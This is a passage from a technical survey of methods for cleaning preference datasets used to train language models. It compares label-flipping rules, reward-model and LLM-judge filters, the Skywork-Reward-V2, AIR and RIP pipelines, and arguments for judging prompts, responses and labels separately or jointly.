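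Flipping corrects more labels than it spoils only if the judge's probability against the label exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, which is 0.8 here. A rule that flips every label the judge disagrees with would also flip at 0.75, where the label is wrong only 43 percent of the time. To bring the error rate among swapped pairs down to 20 percent, the judge would have to be about 94 percent sure. The break-even point is higher for cleaner datasets, reaching 0.95 at a flip rate of 0.05.

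The calculation assumes that the judge's probabilities are accurate and that its mistakes are independent of the annotator's. If both favor long answers, the judge will confirm wrong labels. The calculation also assumes that one response really is better, which isn't true when reasonable annotators disagree.

### Three ways to find suspect labels

The reward-gap method uses reward models trained on the same dataset that is being inspected. In Yeh and Li's version, the curator trains eight of them on all the pairs, changing only the random seed. Each model scores both responses in every pair, and the curator averages the eight score gaps. The curator ranks the pairs by average gap and treats a fixed share at the bottom, between 10 and 40 percent, as mislabeled.

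This can work because a reward model mostly learns patterns that many labels share. It will often contradict an isolated wrong label, even one it trained on, and averaging across models reduces the effect of quirks in any single training run. But an error that many annotators make is also a pattern, so the models will learn it. The fixed share is also a problem, since a cutoff of 20 percent marks a fifth of the pairs as wrong even in a dataset with no errors.

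*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that the 20 percent of pairs with the lowest gaps made a reward model worse on test data, and that flipping their labels made it better. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a simpler version with one reward model, which flipped the labels of every pair with a negative gap. These pairs made up 25 percent of Anthropic-HH and 20 percent of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. On both datasets, DPO produced larger gains with the flipped labels than with the originals. The flips helped overall, but this doesn't show how many of them were correct. The 25 percent matches the hand count by Yeh and colleagues, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of pairs.

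Committee voting uses public reward models instead of ones trained in-house. Yeh and Li chose six from the leaderboard of RewardBench, which tests how well such models pick the better response. They took the highest-scoring models that output a plain score and had not been trained on the test data. Each model votes against the label if its reward gap is negative. The curator then acts on either a unanimous vote or a majority of at least four.

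The public models did not learn from the labels under inspection, so they can catch a mistake that runs through the whole dataset. Their unanimous vote is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Six models that each err on a quarter of pairs will all be wrong about one pair in 4,096 if their errors are independent, but about one in four if they always make the same mistakes. Public reward models are probably less independent than their number suggests. In 2025, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had trained on very similar data.

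Re-judging by an LLM is the simplest of the three to set up, since it takes only a prompt that asks for two scores. Argilla used GPT-4 Turbo and Yeh and Li used GPT-4o, and both put the responses in random order. This keeps a preference for the first position from always favoring the chosen response, but the preference can still affect any single verdict. Yeh and Li leave the label unchanged when the scores are equal. Unlike a reward gap, a one-point difference on the judge's scale can't be read directly as a probability, so the curator cannot easily tell whether the verdict clears the break-even point for flipping the label.

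Kong, Xu and colleagues address that problem in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* by estimating the cutoff from the data. They first train a model on about 50 pairs with trusted labels. For every other pair, they use the model to compute the log perplexity of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Flipping a label reverses the sign of this difference, so the values should form two bell curves, one for right labels and its mirror image for wrong ones. They fit both curves and flip the labels of pairs beyond the point where the curves cross, because those labels are more likely wrong than right. The method did well in their tests, but they had injected the flips at random.

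### Skywork-Reward-V2

The largest trial of these ideas comes from the developer Skywork AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They removed duplicates and overlap with benchmarks, but did not rewrite prompts or responses. They chose which pairs to keep mainly by checking whether each pair's label agreed with other judgments.

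The first stage covered about a million pairs. Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, what a good answer should contain, and how to judge this particular case. Human annotators then checked some of the pairs. They could use a search engine for facts and have a language model run code, but they had to make the final decision themselves. Their labels formed the gold set, and labels from language models formed the silver set. The team went through the following steps eight times:

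1. Train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set.
2. For each gold pair, look for similar pairs among the unchecked ones. A gold pair that the reward model got wrong brought in eight neighbors, and one that it got right with a probability of 0.9 brought in only one.
3. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and combine their answers.

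The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. A pair stayed if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again using gold examples. The team also trained a separate "gold" reward model only on human-verified labels. A pair could pass if its label agreed with this gold model and with either the first reward model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed this check without any new annotation.

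Humans did a small share of the work. Fewer than 20 annotators produced roughly 100,000 labels over about nine months, at a combined rate of 2,000 to 3,000 a week. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Either more data or better data could explain this result, so the team ran comparisons on an earlier version with 16 million pairs. The table shows average benchmark scores after the eight rounds of the first stage.

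| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, no filter | 72.2 |
| Filtered by a reward model and language models, no human guidance | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | 83.0 |

Adding more data without filtering it did little. The unfiltered data had started at 70.0, and 12 million more unfiltered pairs in the second stage did not produce a better model than the small seed dataset had. But 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8 percent of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter one.

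Comparisons within the first round help explain where the quality came from. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance. In a separate comparison of human methods, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. Those who also had the generated descriptions added 1.1, and those who could use search and other tools as well added 3.2. A second opinion on the label therefore helped little unless the annotator could check the facts. These tests used language models from 2025 or earlier, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether stronger models could check the labels without human annotators.

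The flipped pairs are the best evidence for the label view. The filter had thrown these pairs out, but reversing their labels, with the prompts and responses unchanged, produced a gain of 4 points. The gain depended on good judgments, since flips made without human guidance added only 0.3 points. When people checked samples from the second stage, they agreed with 92 percent of the flips made by Skywork's two reward models together, but with only 60 percent of those made by two older public reward models combined.

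However, the process also removed some vague prompts and some pairs of nearly equal responses, as well as changing labels. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, such as two requests for clarification that differed only in wording. This may have helped on the benchmarks, where Liu and colleagues noticed that one response is usually clearly better.

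### Flips that depend on the pair

One objection to the flip model is that annotators don't make mistakes at random. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that people err more often when two responses are close in quality. In one of their examples, a single language model writes both responses, and the responses' true scores follow a bell curve. Annotators of a given skill label 67.5 percent of pairs correctly, rising to 84 percent if the scores have ten times the variance.

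The prompt and the length of the responses may also matter. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated errors that cluster in certain pairs, depending on features such as length and perplexity. They flipped 40 percent of the labels in UltraFeedback this way and trained a small model, Pythia-1B. The model picked the better of two test responses 52 percent of the time with ordinary DPO, 54 percent with conservative DPO and 48 percent with robust DPO, so the two corrections were of almost no use. *Secrets of RLHF* likewise says that methods that ignore the content of a pair are poorly suited to preferences.

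One reply is that the Bradley-Terry formula already covers much of this, since it makes labels less predictable when responses are close. The flip rate only has to account for additional mistakes, and those do not have to be evenly spread. As long as each pair's flip rate is below one half, most annotators would still choose the better response, and a model with enough data can learn the right order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only this order to choose among responses. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses an upper limit on the flip rate to extend guarantees for random flips to flips that become more common near the boundary between the two labels.

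Xu and colleagues also give each pair its own flip rate. They keep the formula for the observed preference but replace $\varepsilon$ with an estimate based on the pair's length, perplexity and reward gap. A pair with an estimated rate of 0.5 then has no effect on training, and a rate above 0.5 reverses the update, which in effect flips the label. In the simulation with 40 percent flips, this method reached 71 percent accuracy. The test favored the method because the simulated errors came from the same type of formula that it fits, although the researchers let it use only length. Without added flips, accuracy rose from 68 to 73 percent, but the model's own responses won no more often than those from ordinary DPO.

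*RE-PO* (2025) instead estimates how reliable each annotator is, and weights each label in training by the probability that it is correct. In the earlier example, with the judge at 0.9, the label was 69 percent likely to be wrong. If the label came from someone who errs only 5 percent of the time, that figure drops to 32 percent and the label should stand. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each label as correct, flipped or a tie. It had the highest average win rate among the robust methods in its tests, but it relies on the margin of the model being trained to distinguish the three cases. All these methods are circular to some degree, because they need a model that already has a fair idea of which responses are better to estimate which labels are wrong.

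A different kind of bias arises when labels favor one source, as in the Orca dataset that Argilla cleaned. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that one-sided errors can be equivalent to random ones. Suppose the first response is truly better in 80 percent of pairs, and annotators always label those pairs correctly but mislabel half of the others. If a curator then shuffles the order of the responses, the errors are equivalent to a uniform flip rate of 0.1.

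They also propose losses that do not require the flip rate. A loss is symmetric if its values at $m$ and $-m$ always add up to a constant $K$. With random flips, the average loss is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\big(K - \ell(m)\big) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon K$$

For any flip rate below one half, this is lowest where the clean loss $\ell(m)$ is lowest. The DPO loss does not have this property, but $\sigma(-m)$ does. The equivalence proof allows errors to depend on the position of the better response but not on the text. If the favored source has a recognizable style, shuffling doesn't hide it, and a reward model can still learn to favor that style.

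The replies also fail where annotators are wrong more often than right, as they might be with confident false answers on technical subjects. Most labels would then favor the worse response, and a model trained on them would learn the same preference. Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the dataset, such as the searches and code runs that Skywork's annotators used.

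## The view that each part needs its own test

Flipping labels while leaving everything else unchanged raised the score of Skywork's reward model by 4 points. Such clean comparisons are rare. A new preference dataset usually has new prompts, new response models and a new way of labeling, so a developer who gets a better model from it can't tell which of the three changes helped. *AIR* (He et al.), which stands for annotations, instructions and response pairs, raises this problem and proposes changing one part at a time, holding the other two fixed, and keeping the version that trains the best model. This produces a separate rule for each part. Knowing which part is at fault can also save money, since relabeling existing responses is usually cheaper than collecting new ones.

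### Changing one part at a time

He and colleagues started every run from the same model, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 8B after SFT but before preference training. Most of their prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, 33,717 of which were short enough to use. Seventeen open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters supplied the responses, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored them from 0 to 9. The team built 30,000 preference pairs for each experiment and always ran DPO with the same settings.

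They measured the results on six benchmarks. In four of them (MT-Bench, ArenaHard, AlpacaEval 2.0 and WildBench), a GPT-4 model judges answers to open-ended requests. The other two, LiveBench and the Eurus suite, contain mathematics, code and other tasks whose answers a program can check. The averages in the two tables below exclude AlpacaEval 2.0.

The other parts were only loosely fixed in these tests. A new prompt needs new responses, and new responses need new labels, so He and colleagues could hold only the procedures constant, not the texts. Comparing labeling methods raised a smaller version of this problem. The team kept the prompts and the number of pairs the same, but two responses with equal scores can't form a pair, and different methods give ties between different responses, so the pairs themselves could differ.

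### Scoring one response or two

The label experiment compared six sets of instructions for the judge. The simplest shows the judge a single response and asks for a score, with no guidelines and no explanation. The other five show the judge two responses and ask it to score each. Some of these describe what the scores mean, and some ask the judge to list pros and cons first. In the most elaborate version, a small model writes four to seven yes-or-no questions about the user's request, and the judge answers them for both responses before scoring.

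The simplest method produced the best model, which averaged 43.45, compared with 40.33 for the model produced by the most elaborate method. He and colleagues then repeated the comparison twice, once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and once with prompts from UltraFeedback.

| Instructions to the judge | Qwen as judge | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One response, score only | 43.42 | 42.66 |
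| Two responses, scores only | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| Two responses, with guidelines | 41.79 | 41.35 |
| Two responses, with explanation | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Two responses, with guidelines and explanation | 41.04 | 41.93 |
| Two responses, with explanation and questions about the request | 40.81 | 40.51 |

These averages are recalculated from the paper's benchmark scores because three of the printed averages are off by up to a point. Scoring one response at a time came first in both repetitions, though it led the runner-up by only 0.7 points with UltraFeedback prompts.

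Comparing two texts draws attention to whatever differs between them, including things that shouldn't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) give independent evidence for this mechanism in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench and rewrote the one a judge had liked less to make it more assertive, wordy or flattering. Judges who compared the two side by side switched to the rewritten response in about 35 percent of cases, while judges who scored each response alone switched in 9 percent.

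Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *MENLO* when they measured how well judge models agreed with people. Their dataset has 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties, and annotators graded each response from 1 to 5. All eight judge models were 10 to 18 percentage points better at predicting the human preference when they graded both responses together. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 42 to 59 percent.

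Ties may explain much of this conflict. When Tripathi and colleagues gave judges pairs of equal quality, single scores were equal in 85 to 93 percent of cases, while side-by-side comparisons ended in a tie in only 2 to 7 percent. In MENLO, a tie counts as a mistake if people preferred one of the responses, but a curator building a preference dataset drops the tied pair, so the model never trains on a guess. A judge that often gives tied scores could therefore do badly on MENLO and still produce good training data. MENLO also measures only the judge's accuracy, whereas AIR measures the performance of the model trained on the judge's labels.

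Of the six methods, He and colleagues added guidelines and explanations only to the side-by-side versions, so their experiment can't show whether detailed criteria would help a judge that sees one response at a time. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests roughly that case. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored single responses from 0 to 100, either overall or against a checklist written for the particular request. DPO on the overall scores lowered a 7-billion-parameter model from 78.1 to 76.1 on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, while DPO on the checklist scores raised it to 84.1.

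In AIR, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the questions from the user's request alone. In the checklist study, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the checklists from the request and several responses of varying quality, and programs helped check items such as word counts. The checklist scores also determined which 40 percent of pairs to keep, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better labels from the effect of choosing different pairs, the same problem that AIR criticizes. Still, the result is enough to reject the general rule that simpler instructions give better labels. Scoring one response at a time has better support, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* combines it with written criteria such as correctness, depth and specificity.

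### The spread of scores as a test of prompts

For prompts, He and colleagues recommend a test that doesn't look at the wording at all. They collect the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of the responses that different models gave to a prompt and compute the variance,

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. Scores of 8, 7, 7 and 6 have a variance of 0.5, and scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3 have a variance of 5. The rule keeps prompts with a variance of at most 1.5. The reasoning is that a wide spread often comes from a vague prompt or from obvious errors, while a narrow one leaves finer differences for the model to learn.

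One conversation in the paper's appendix shows how this might work. A user asks for summaries of two marketing courses, and each time the assistant replies with the same remark about lemon juice. The user then asks another marketing question. Some models would probably ignore the nonsense in the earlier turns while others would copy it, so the scores would spread out and the prompt would fail the test.

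In the main comparison, the low-variance prompts scored an average of 2.2 points higher than prompts that two LLM judges had rated 5 out of 5 for clarity, specificity and coherence. He and colleagues call the judge-based method InsTag, although it doesn't count tags. They also tried multi-turn conversations, which added 0.7 points on the second turn of MT-Bench and nothing on single-turn benchmarks.

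The 2.2 points are good evidence that the choice of prompts matters, but not that curators can test prompts separately, because the winning test needs several responses to each prompt and a score for each response. A prompt could do well on it because the answers are easy or the judge is lenient. A prompt also passes if every model fails it equally. If all 17 models invented the missing cover letter in the earlier example and the judge scored each letter 7, the variance would be zero and the prompt would pass.

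The test also overlaps with the rule for choosing response pairs. If two scores are drawn independently from the same prompt, their average squared difference is $2v$. A variance limit of 1.5 therefore keeps the typical gap at or below $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7 points. A curator who filters prompts this way has restricted the score gaps before setting a rule for them.

The result also depends on which models write the responses. If 16 models score 7 on a prompt and one scores 0, the variance is 2.7, and the prompt fails because of a single weak model. Phi-3-mini probably had this effect in AIR's pool, since its responses averaged 3.59 and no other model averaged below 5.4.

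Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, reached nearly the opposite rule. They sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, and used a reward model to estimate the probability that each response would beat each of the others. Their measure is the variance of those probabilities:

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\Big(\sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

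It is zero when all the responses are equally good and approaches 0.25 when every comparison has a clear winner. They kept the prompts with the highest values, because DPO learns little from comparing responses of equal quality. With prompts from real chatbot users, training on the top half gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 36.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 33.6 percent for a random half and 32.9 percent for the bottom half. The differences were smaller with UltraFeedback prompts, where the win rates were 36.2, 34.9 and 34.8 percent in the same order.

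Each rule could be right about its own data. A wide spread among 17 models may only show that some of them are weak, whereas a wide spread among one model's own responses shows that it can write a good answer but doesn't do so reliably, which DPO can fix. If both are right, any rule for prompts depends on where the responses come from, and He and colleagues can't claim that theirs applies to prompts in general.

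In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) give a stronger argument for treating prompts separately. They sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by quality and sampled many responses to each from the same model. Better prompts raised the scores of both the best and the worst responses. This is a reason to repair prompts first, because a rule for picking pairs can't select a good response if the model never wrote one.

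Their method samples two responses to each prompt and has GPT-4o rewrite the prompt if the worse response scores below a threshold. The model then answers the new version. DPO on the repaired data raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 18.8 percent, compared with 11.9 percent for the original prompts. Dropping low-reward examples instead gave 9.0 percent, though it also left less data. Human reviewers judged that 88.4 percent of the rewritten prompts kept the original task.

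However, Lee and colleagues also find weak prompts by scoring responses, as does RIP, an earlier method for filtering prompts. Their reward model's decisions about whether a prompt needed rewriting matched human judgment in 77 percent of 30 examples. Since every rewritten prompt gets new responses and a new label, the gain of 6.9 points comes from changes to all three parts, even if GPT-4o edited only the prompt.

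### Adding the rules in one order

After testing the parts separately, He and colleagues combined their rules. They reduced the dataset to 14,000 pairs and kept that size throughout, so none of the gains come from more data. They began with labels from the plain side-by-side method and added one rule at a time. The last two columns below show the gains separately for the three benchmarks that an LLM judges and the two with checkable answers.

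| Rule added | Average | Gain | Gain, LLM-judged | Gain, checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.37 | | | |
| Score one response at a time | 42.15 | 1.78 | 2.54 | 0.64 |
| Moderate score gaps | 42.60 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| High scores for chosen responses | 43.96 | 1.36 | 2.12 | 0.24 |
| Pair an on-policy with an off-policy response | 44.61 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Low-variance prompts | 45.68 | 1.07 | 1.74 | 0.09 |

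The Tülu model scored 34.03 before any preference training. Ordinary DPO added 6.3 points. The five rules added another 5.3, a large gain from better data selection, and every rule raised the average.

The five rules together added 7.6 points on benchmarks that use an LLM judge and 1.9 on the others. Some difference is unsurprising, because preference training mainly affects how a model handles open-ended requests. But an LLM also chose the training pairs, so some of the 7.6 points may come from preferences that LLM judges share. The prompt rule added almost nothing on benchmarks where a program could check the answers.

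The gain from each rule can depend on which rules came before it, so the table doesn't show how much each rule is worth. Suppose a prompt rule and a label rule mostly remove the same bad pairs, and each would add 2 points alone but the two together only 2.5. Whichever rule the curator adds first gets credit for 2 points, and the other gets credit for 0.5. AIR's prompt rule came last, after two rules that had already removed pairs by score. If it had come first, it might have gained more than 1.07 points, and the rule for high scores might have gained less than 1.36.

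Statisticians call this an interaction. For two rules that are each off (0) or on (1), with a benchmark score $f$ for every combination, it is

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

In the invented case, with scores measured relative to using neither rule, $I$ is 2.5 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1.5 points. An interaction can also be positive, when two rules work only in combination. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that experiments that change one factor at a time cannot discover such an advantage. A full factorial design avoids this problem by testing every combination. For five rules that means $2^5 = 32$ training runs, of which AIR's table contains six.

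The effect of each part can be estimated without testing every combination. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent in 8 runs instead of 16, choosing the combinations so that interactions between two components couldn't distort the estimate for any single one. With five rules, a well-chosen set of 16 runs can estimate the effect of each rule and all ten interactions between pairs, if interactions among three or more rules are negligible.

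Four of the side-by-side methods in AIR's label experiments cover every combination of guidelines and explanations, which makes them a small factorial design. With Qwen as the judge, adding either one alone helped, but adding both did slightly worse than adding neither, an interaction of −1.4 points. With UltraFeedback prompts, the interaction was +1.2 points.

The effect may really reverse with a different judge and different prompts, or the reversal may be noise from one training run to the next. If it is noise, the two figures suggest that chance alone would typically shift the difference between two runs by about 0.9 points. That estimate is rough because it rests on only two figures, but the steps of 0.45 and 0.65 in the table are smaller than that. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether the reversal is real.

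He and colleagues can fairly reply that they had already tested the rules separately, so they don't rely on the stepwise table to prove that each one works. The table only has to show that the rules don't cancel each other out when a developer uses them all, and it does show that for one order. The repetitions also support the main findings. Scoring one response at a time beat the plain side-by-side method by 1.8 points in the table, 2.2 with Qwen as the judge and 1.3 with UltraFeedback prompts. With Qwen, low-variance prompts also did best on every benchmark except Eurus.

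Those repetitions changed the judge or the source of the prompts, but still tested one part at a time, on the same Tülu model and with DPO. They make it more likely that each rule helps on its own, but don't show how the rules combine. He and colleagues leave such interactions to future work. Compute is not much of an obstacle to the 16-run design, since the label comparisons alone took 18 training runs. Separating the parts would be harder, because changing how the judge scores responses also changes the variance of those scores, so the label rule would still influence which prompts pass.

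## The view that the whole example should be judged together

Supporters of joint cleaning would judge each example by its prompt, responses and label together, because a fault in one part may be visible only in another. They see links like the one between AIR's label and prompt rules as a reason to do this.

### What counts as a clean example

Yeh and Li defined preference data cleaning in these terms in September 2025. They write an example as $d = (x, y_1, y_2, l)$, where the label $l$ says which of the two responses is better, and assume that a dataset is a mixture:

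$$\mathbb{P} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+ + \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-$$

Clean examples come from $\mathbb{P}_+$ and unclean ones from $\mathbb{P}_-$, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples that are unclean. A clean example has a good prompt, two candidate responses and a reliable label. The curator's task is to remove or correct every unclean example.

Under the definition, poor responses make an example unclean only if both are poor. Allowing one poor response suits preference data, which depends on contrast between the two responses.

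If $p_+(d)$ and $p_-(d)$ are the probabilities of drawing $d$ from the clean and the unclean distribution, then

$$P(\text{unclean} \mid d) = \frac{\alpha\, p_-(d)}{(1-\alpha)\, p_+(d) + \alpha\, p_-(d)}$$

Suppose a quarter of the dataset is unclean and an example is three times as likely under $\mathbb{P}_-$ as under $\mathbb{P}_+$. The probability that this example is unclean is then $(3 \times 0.25)/(3 \times 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.5$.

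Both probabilities depend on the whole example. The response "Yes" is a good answer to "Is 91 divisible by 7?" but a useless one to "How do I appeal a parking fine?" Curators who work part by part also read a response with its prompt, but they apply a separate standard to each part. Under joint cleaning, how any part is judged can depend on the others, so poor responses can count against a prompt, and a vague prompt can count against a label.

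### The argument for joint cleaning

The argument starts from the premise that the parts of an example depend on one another. People and models write responses to a particular prompt, and annotators then label those responses. The rewriting experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that prompt quality affects response quality. When GPT-4o revised the prompts, the scores of the best and worst responses both rose, most of all for prompts that had been poor. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025), which introduced UltraMix, also reports a strong correlation between prompt quality and reward-model scores across public preference datasets.

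Joint cleaning also relies on a stronger premise, that a defect in one part shows clearly enough in the others to diagnose a single example. Yeh and Li offer some support. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels a committee of reward models had voted against, and found that many of the prompts were poor. Lee and colleagues measured how closely improvements in a prompt tracked gains in the reward scores of its two responses. But the correlation was below 0.1 for all seven of their criteria, including clarity and answerability, so prompt improvements explained less than 1 percent of the variation in reward gains. The true link is probably stronger, because an LLM judge's five-point ratings are coarse, but two responses still seem to be weak evidence about one prompt.

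The last premise is that the right remedy depends on which part failed. In the same study, rewriting the weak prompts raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 6.9 points, while rewriting the responses instead left it almost unchanged. When GPT-4o rewrote every prompt once, telling it what was wrong with each prompt raised the win rate from 16.2 to 19.5 percent. The toolkit for producing training data described in *CuratorKIT* (2026) applies this premise. It uses a judge's detailed scores to guide the rewriting of weak answers, but it drops a pair if the rejected response is also good, because rewriting an answer can't restore the missing contrast.

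Someone who favors testing each part separately can accept that the parts depend on one another and that remedies differ. The curator could clean in order, repairing prompts first, then responses, then labels. The two sides disagree about whether a curator can find a bad prompt by reading it or needs to see how models respond to it.

### Combining scores for the parts

The definition doesn't specify how to combine judgments of the parts into one decision. Suppose a curator scores the prompt, the responses and the label each from 0 to 1. One example gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another gets 0.7 for all three.

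| Scores | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.243 | 0.3 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.343 | 0.7 |

The averages are equal, but the even example has a higher product and a higher minimum. But the product and the minimum can rank other examples differently. Scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 have a higher product than three scores of 0.6, but a lower minimum.

Averaging the scores for an example's parts lets strength in one part make up for weakness in another. This is reasonable for style and depth in a single answer, but a well-written prompt doesn't correct a reversed label. Taking the minimum instead treats an example as only as good as its worst part. Multiplying the scores is in between, since every part counts but a very low score lowers the result most.

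If each score is the probability that a part is sound, the rules also make different assumptions about how often faults occur together. The fault probabilities in each example add up to 0.9, so if faults never coincide, each example has a 0.1 probability of being sound, and the average is right to rank them equally. The product gives the probability that the whole example is sound if faults are independent, and the minimum gives it if faults coincide as often as possible. Supporters of joint cleaning hold that a defect in one part shows in the others, which implies that faults coincide, so they have reason to prefer a rule close to the minimum. In practice, few judges' scores are accurate probabilities, and taking the minimum of many noisy scores will reject sound examples because of one mistaken rating.

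A curator who wants to repair examples has to keep the separate scores even when the decision is joint, because a single combined score doesn't show what to fix. If the 0.3 is the probability that the label is right, and one response really is better, flipping the label raises that score to 0.7. The first example then beats the second on the average and the product, and ties with it on the minimum. If the 0.3 is the prompt's score, flipping the label doesn't help.

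Existing filters mix these rules. LegalOne's filter applies a minimum rule, removing an example if any score is below 7. CuratorKIT averages each response's scores for several qualities, then requires the chosen response to clear a threshold and the rejected one to fall below it. Its sample configuration uses helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and depth, with a threshold of 0.7. On a scale from 0 to 1, a chosen response that scored 0 for honesty and 1 for the other three qualities would average 0.75 and pass.

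### How RIP filters prompts

The most detailed test of whether responses reveal bad prompts comes from Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, a paper mostly by researchers at Meta. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), removes prompts without reading them. It rests on two hypotheses:

- Low-quality prompts tend to produce low-quality responses.
- Low-quality prompts tend to produce more varied responses, because a model has to guess what the user left out.

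The method uses three measures of a preference pair:

$$m_1 = r(x, y_r), \qquad m_2 = \text{length}(y_r), \qquad m_3 = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

For Yu and colleagues, a good prompt should have a long, high-scoring rejected response and a small reward gap. They focus on the rejected response because earlier studies had found that the worst available response is not always the best one to train against. They consider length because other studies had linked longer responses to better models. The preference for a small gap follows the same reasoning as AIR's variance test, though *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) found that pairs with wider gaps trained better models.

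The main experiment began with 20,000 English prompts from WildChat, each the opening message of a conversation. It then had four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt.
2. A public reward model, ArmoRM, scored them. The best response became the chosen one and the worst became the rejected one.
3. The researchers kept a prompt only if its rejected response was above the median in both reward and length and its reward gap was below the median.
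4. They trained the same Llama model on the remaining pairs with DPO.

They also tried cutoffs at the 25th and 75th percentiles, but the medians worked best. The median reward was 0.126, the median length was 1,878 (probably in characters) and the median gap was 0.042.

This is a minimum rule applied to ranks, since one measure in the wrong half is enough to remove a prompt. It can reject the better of two examples. Suppose two prompts both have long rejected responses. The first has rewards of 0.165 and 0.130, and the rule keeps it because the gap is 0.035. The second has better responses, with rewards of 0.190 and 0.140, but the rule removes it because the gap is 0.050.

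The filter kept 4,538 of the 20,000 prompts. Three independent median cuts would have left an eighth, or 2,500, so the measures overlap. That is what the hypotheses predict if one underlying fault produces all three symptoms. Some of the overlap is arithmetic, however, because the rejected reward appears in two of the measures:

$$\text{Cov}(m_1, m_3) = \text{Cov}\big(r(x,y_r),\, r(x,y_c)\big) - \text{Var}\big(r(x,y_r)\big)$$

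The covariance between the rejected reward and the gap is negative unless the chosen reward tends to rise at least as fast as the rejected one. Prompts with good rejected responses will therefore usually have small gaps, whatever the cause. The cuts on reward and length also overlap. Together they kept 6,762 prompts, whereas independent cuts would have kept 5,000. Poor prompts could explain this overlap, but so could a reward model that gives long answers higher scores.

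### RIP's results

Yu and colleagues compared RIP with filters that use less of the example. Two filters used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct to judge the prompt alone, one by labeling it useful or not useful and the other by scoring it from 0 to 5. Two used InsTag. Two used the prompt and the chosen response, one by perplexity and one by the IFD ratio. The last filter measured how many words the two responses shared. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives length-adjusted win rates.

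| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Prompt judge, yes or no | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Prompt judge, 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| InsTag complexity | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| InsTag diversity | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| Perplexity of chosen response | 14,851 | 45.6 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
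| IFD ratio | 9,902 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| Word overlap between responses | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP came first on all three benchmarks after discarding 77 percent of the data, but its lead over simpler methods depended heavily on the benchmark. The yes-or-no judge is the most useful comparison for the dispute about reading prompts, because it kept nearly as many prompts as RIP. RIP's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.3 points higher than the judge's. Its lead over the best alternative was only 0.5 points on Arena-Hard, well within that benchmark's margin of error of about 2 points, and 0.4 points on WildBench. Six of the seven alternatives lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score, but all seven raised the WildBench score.

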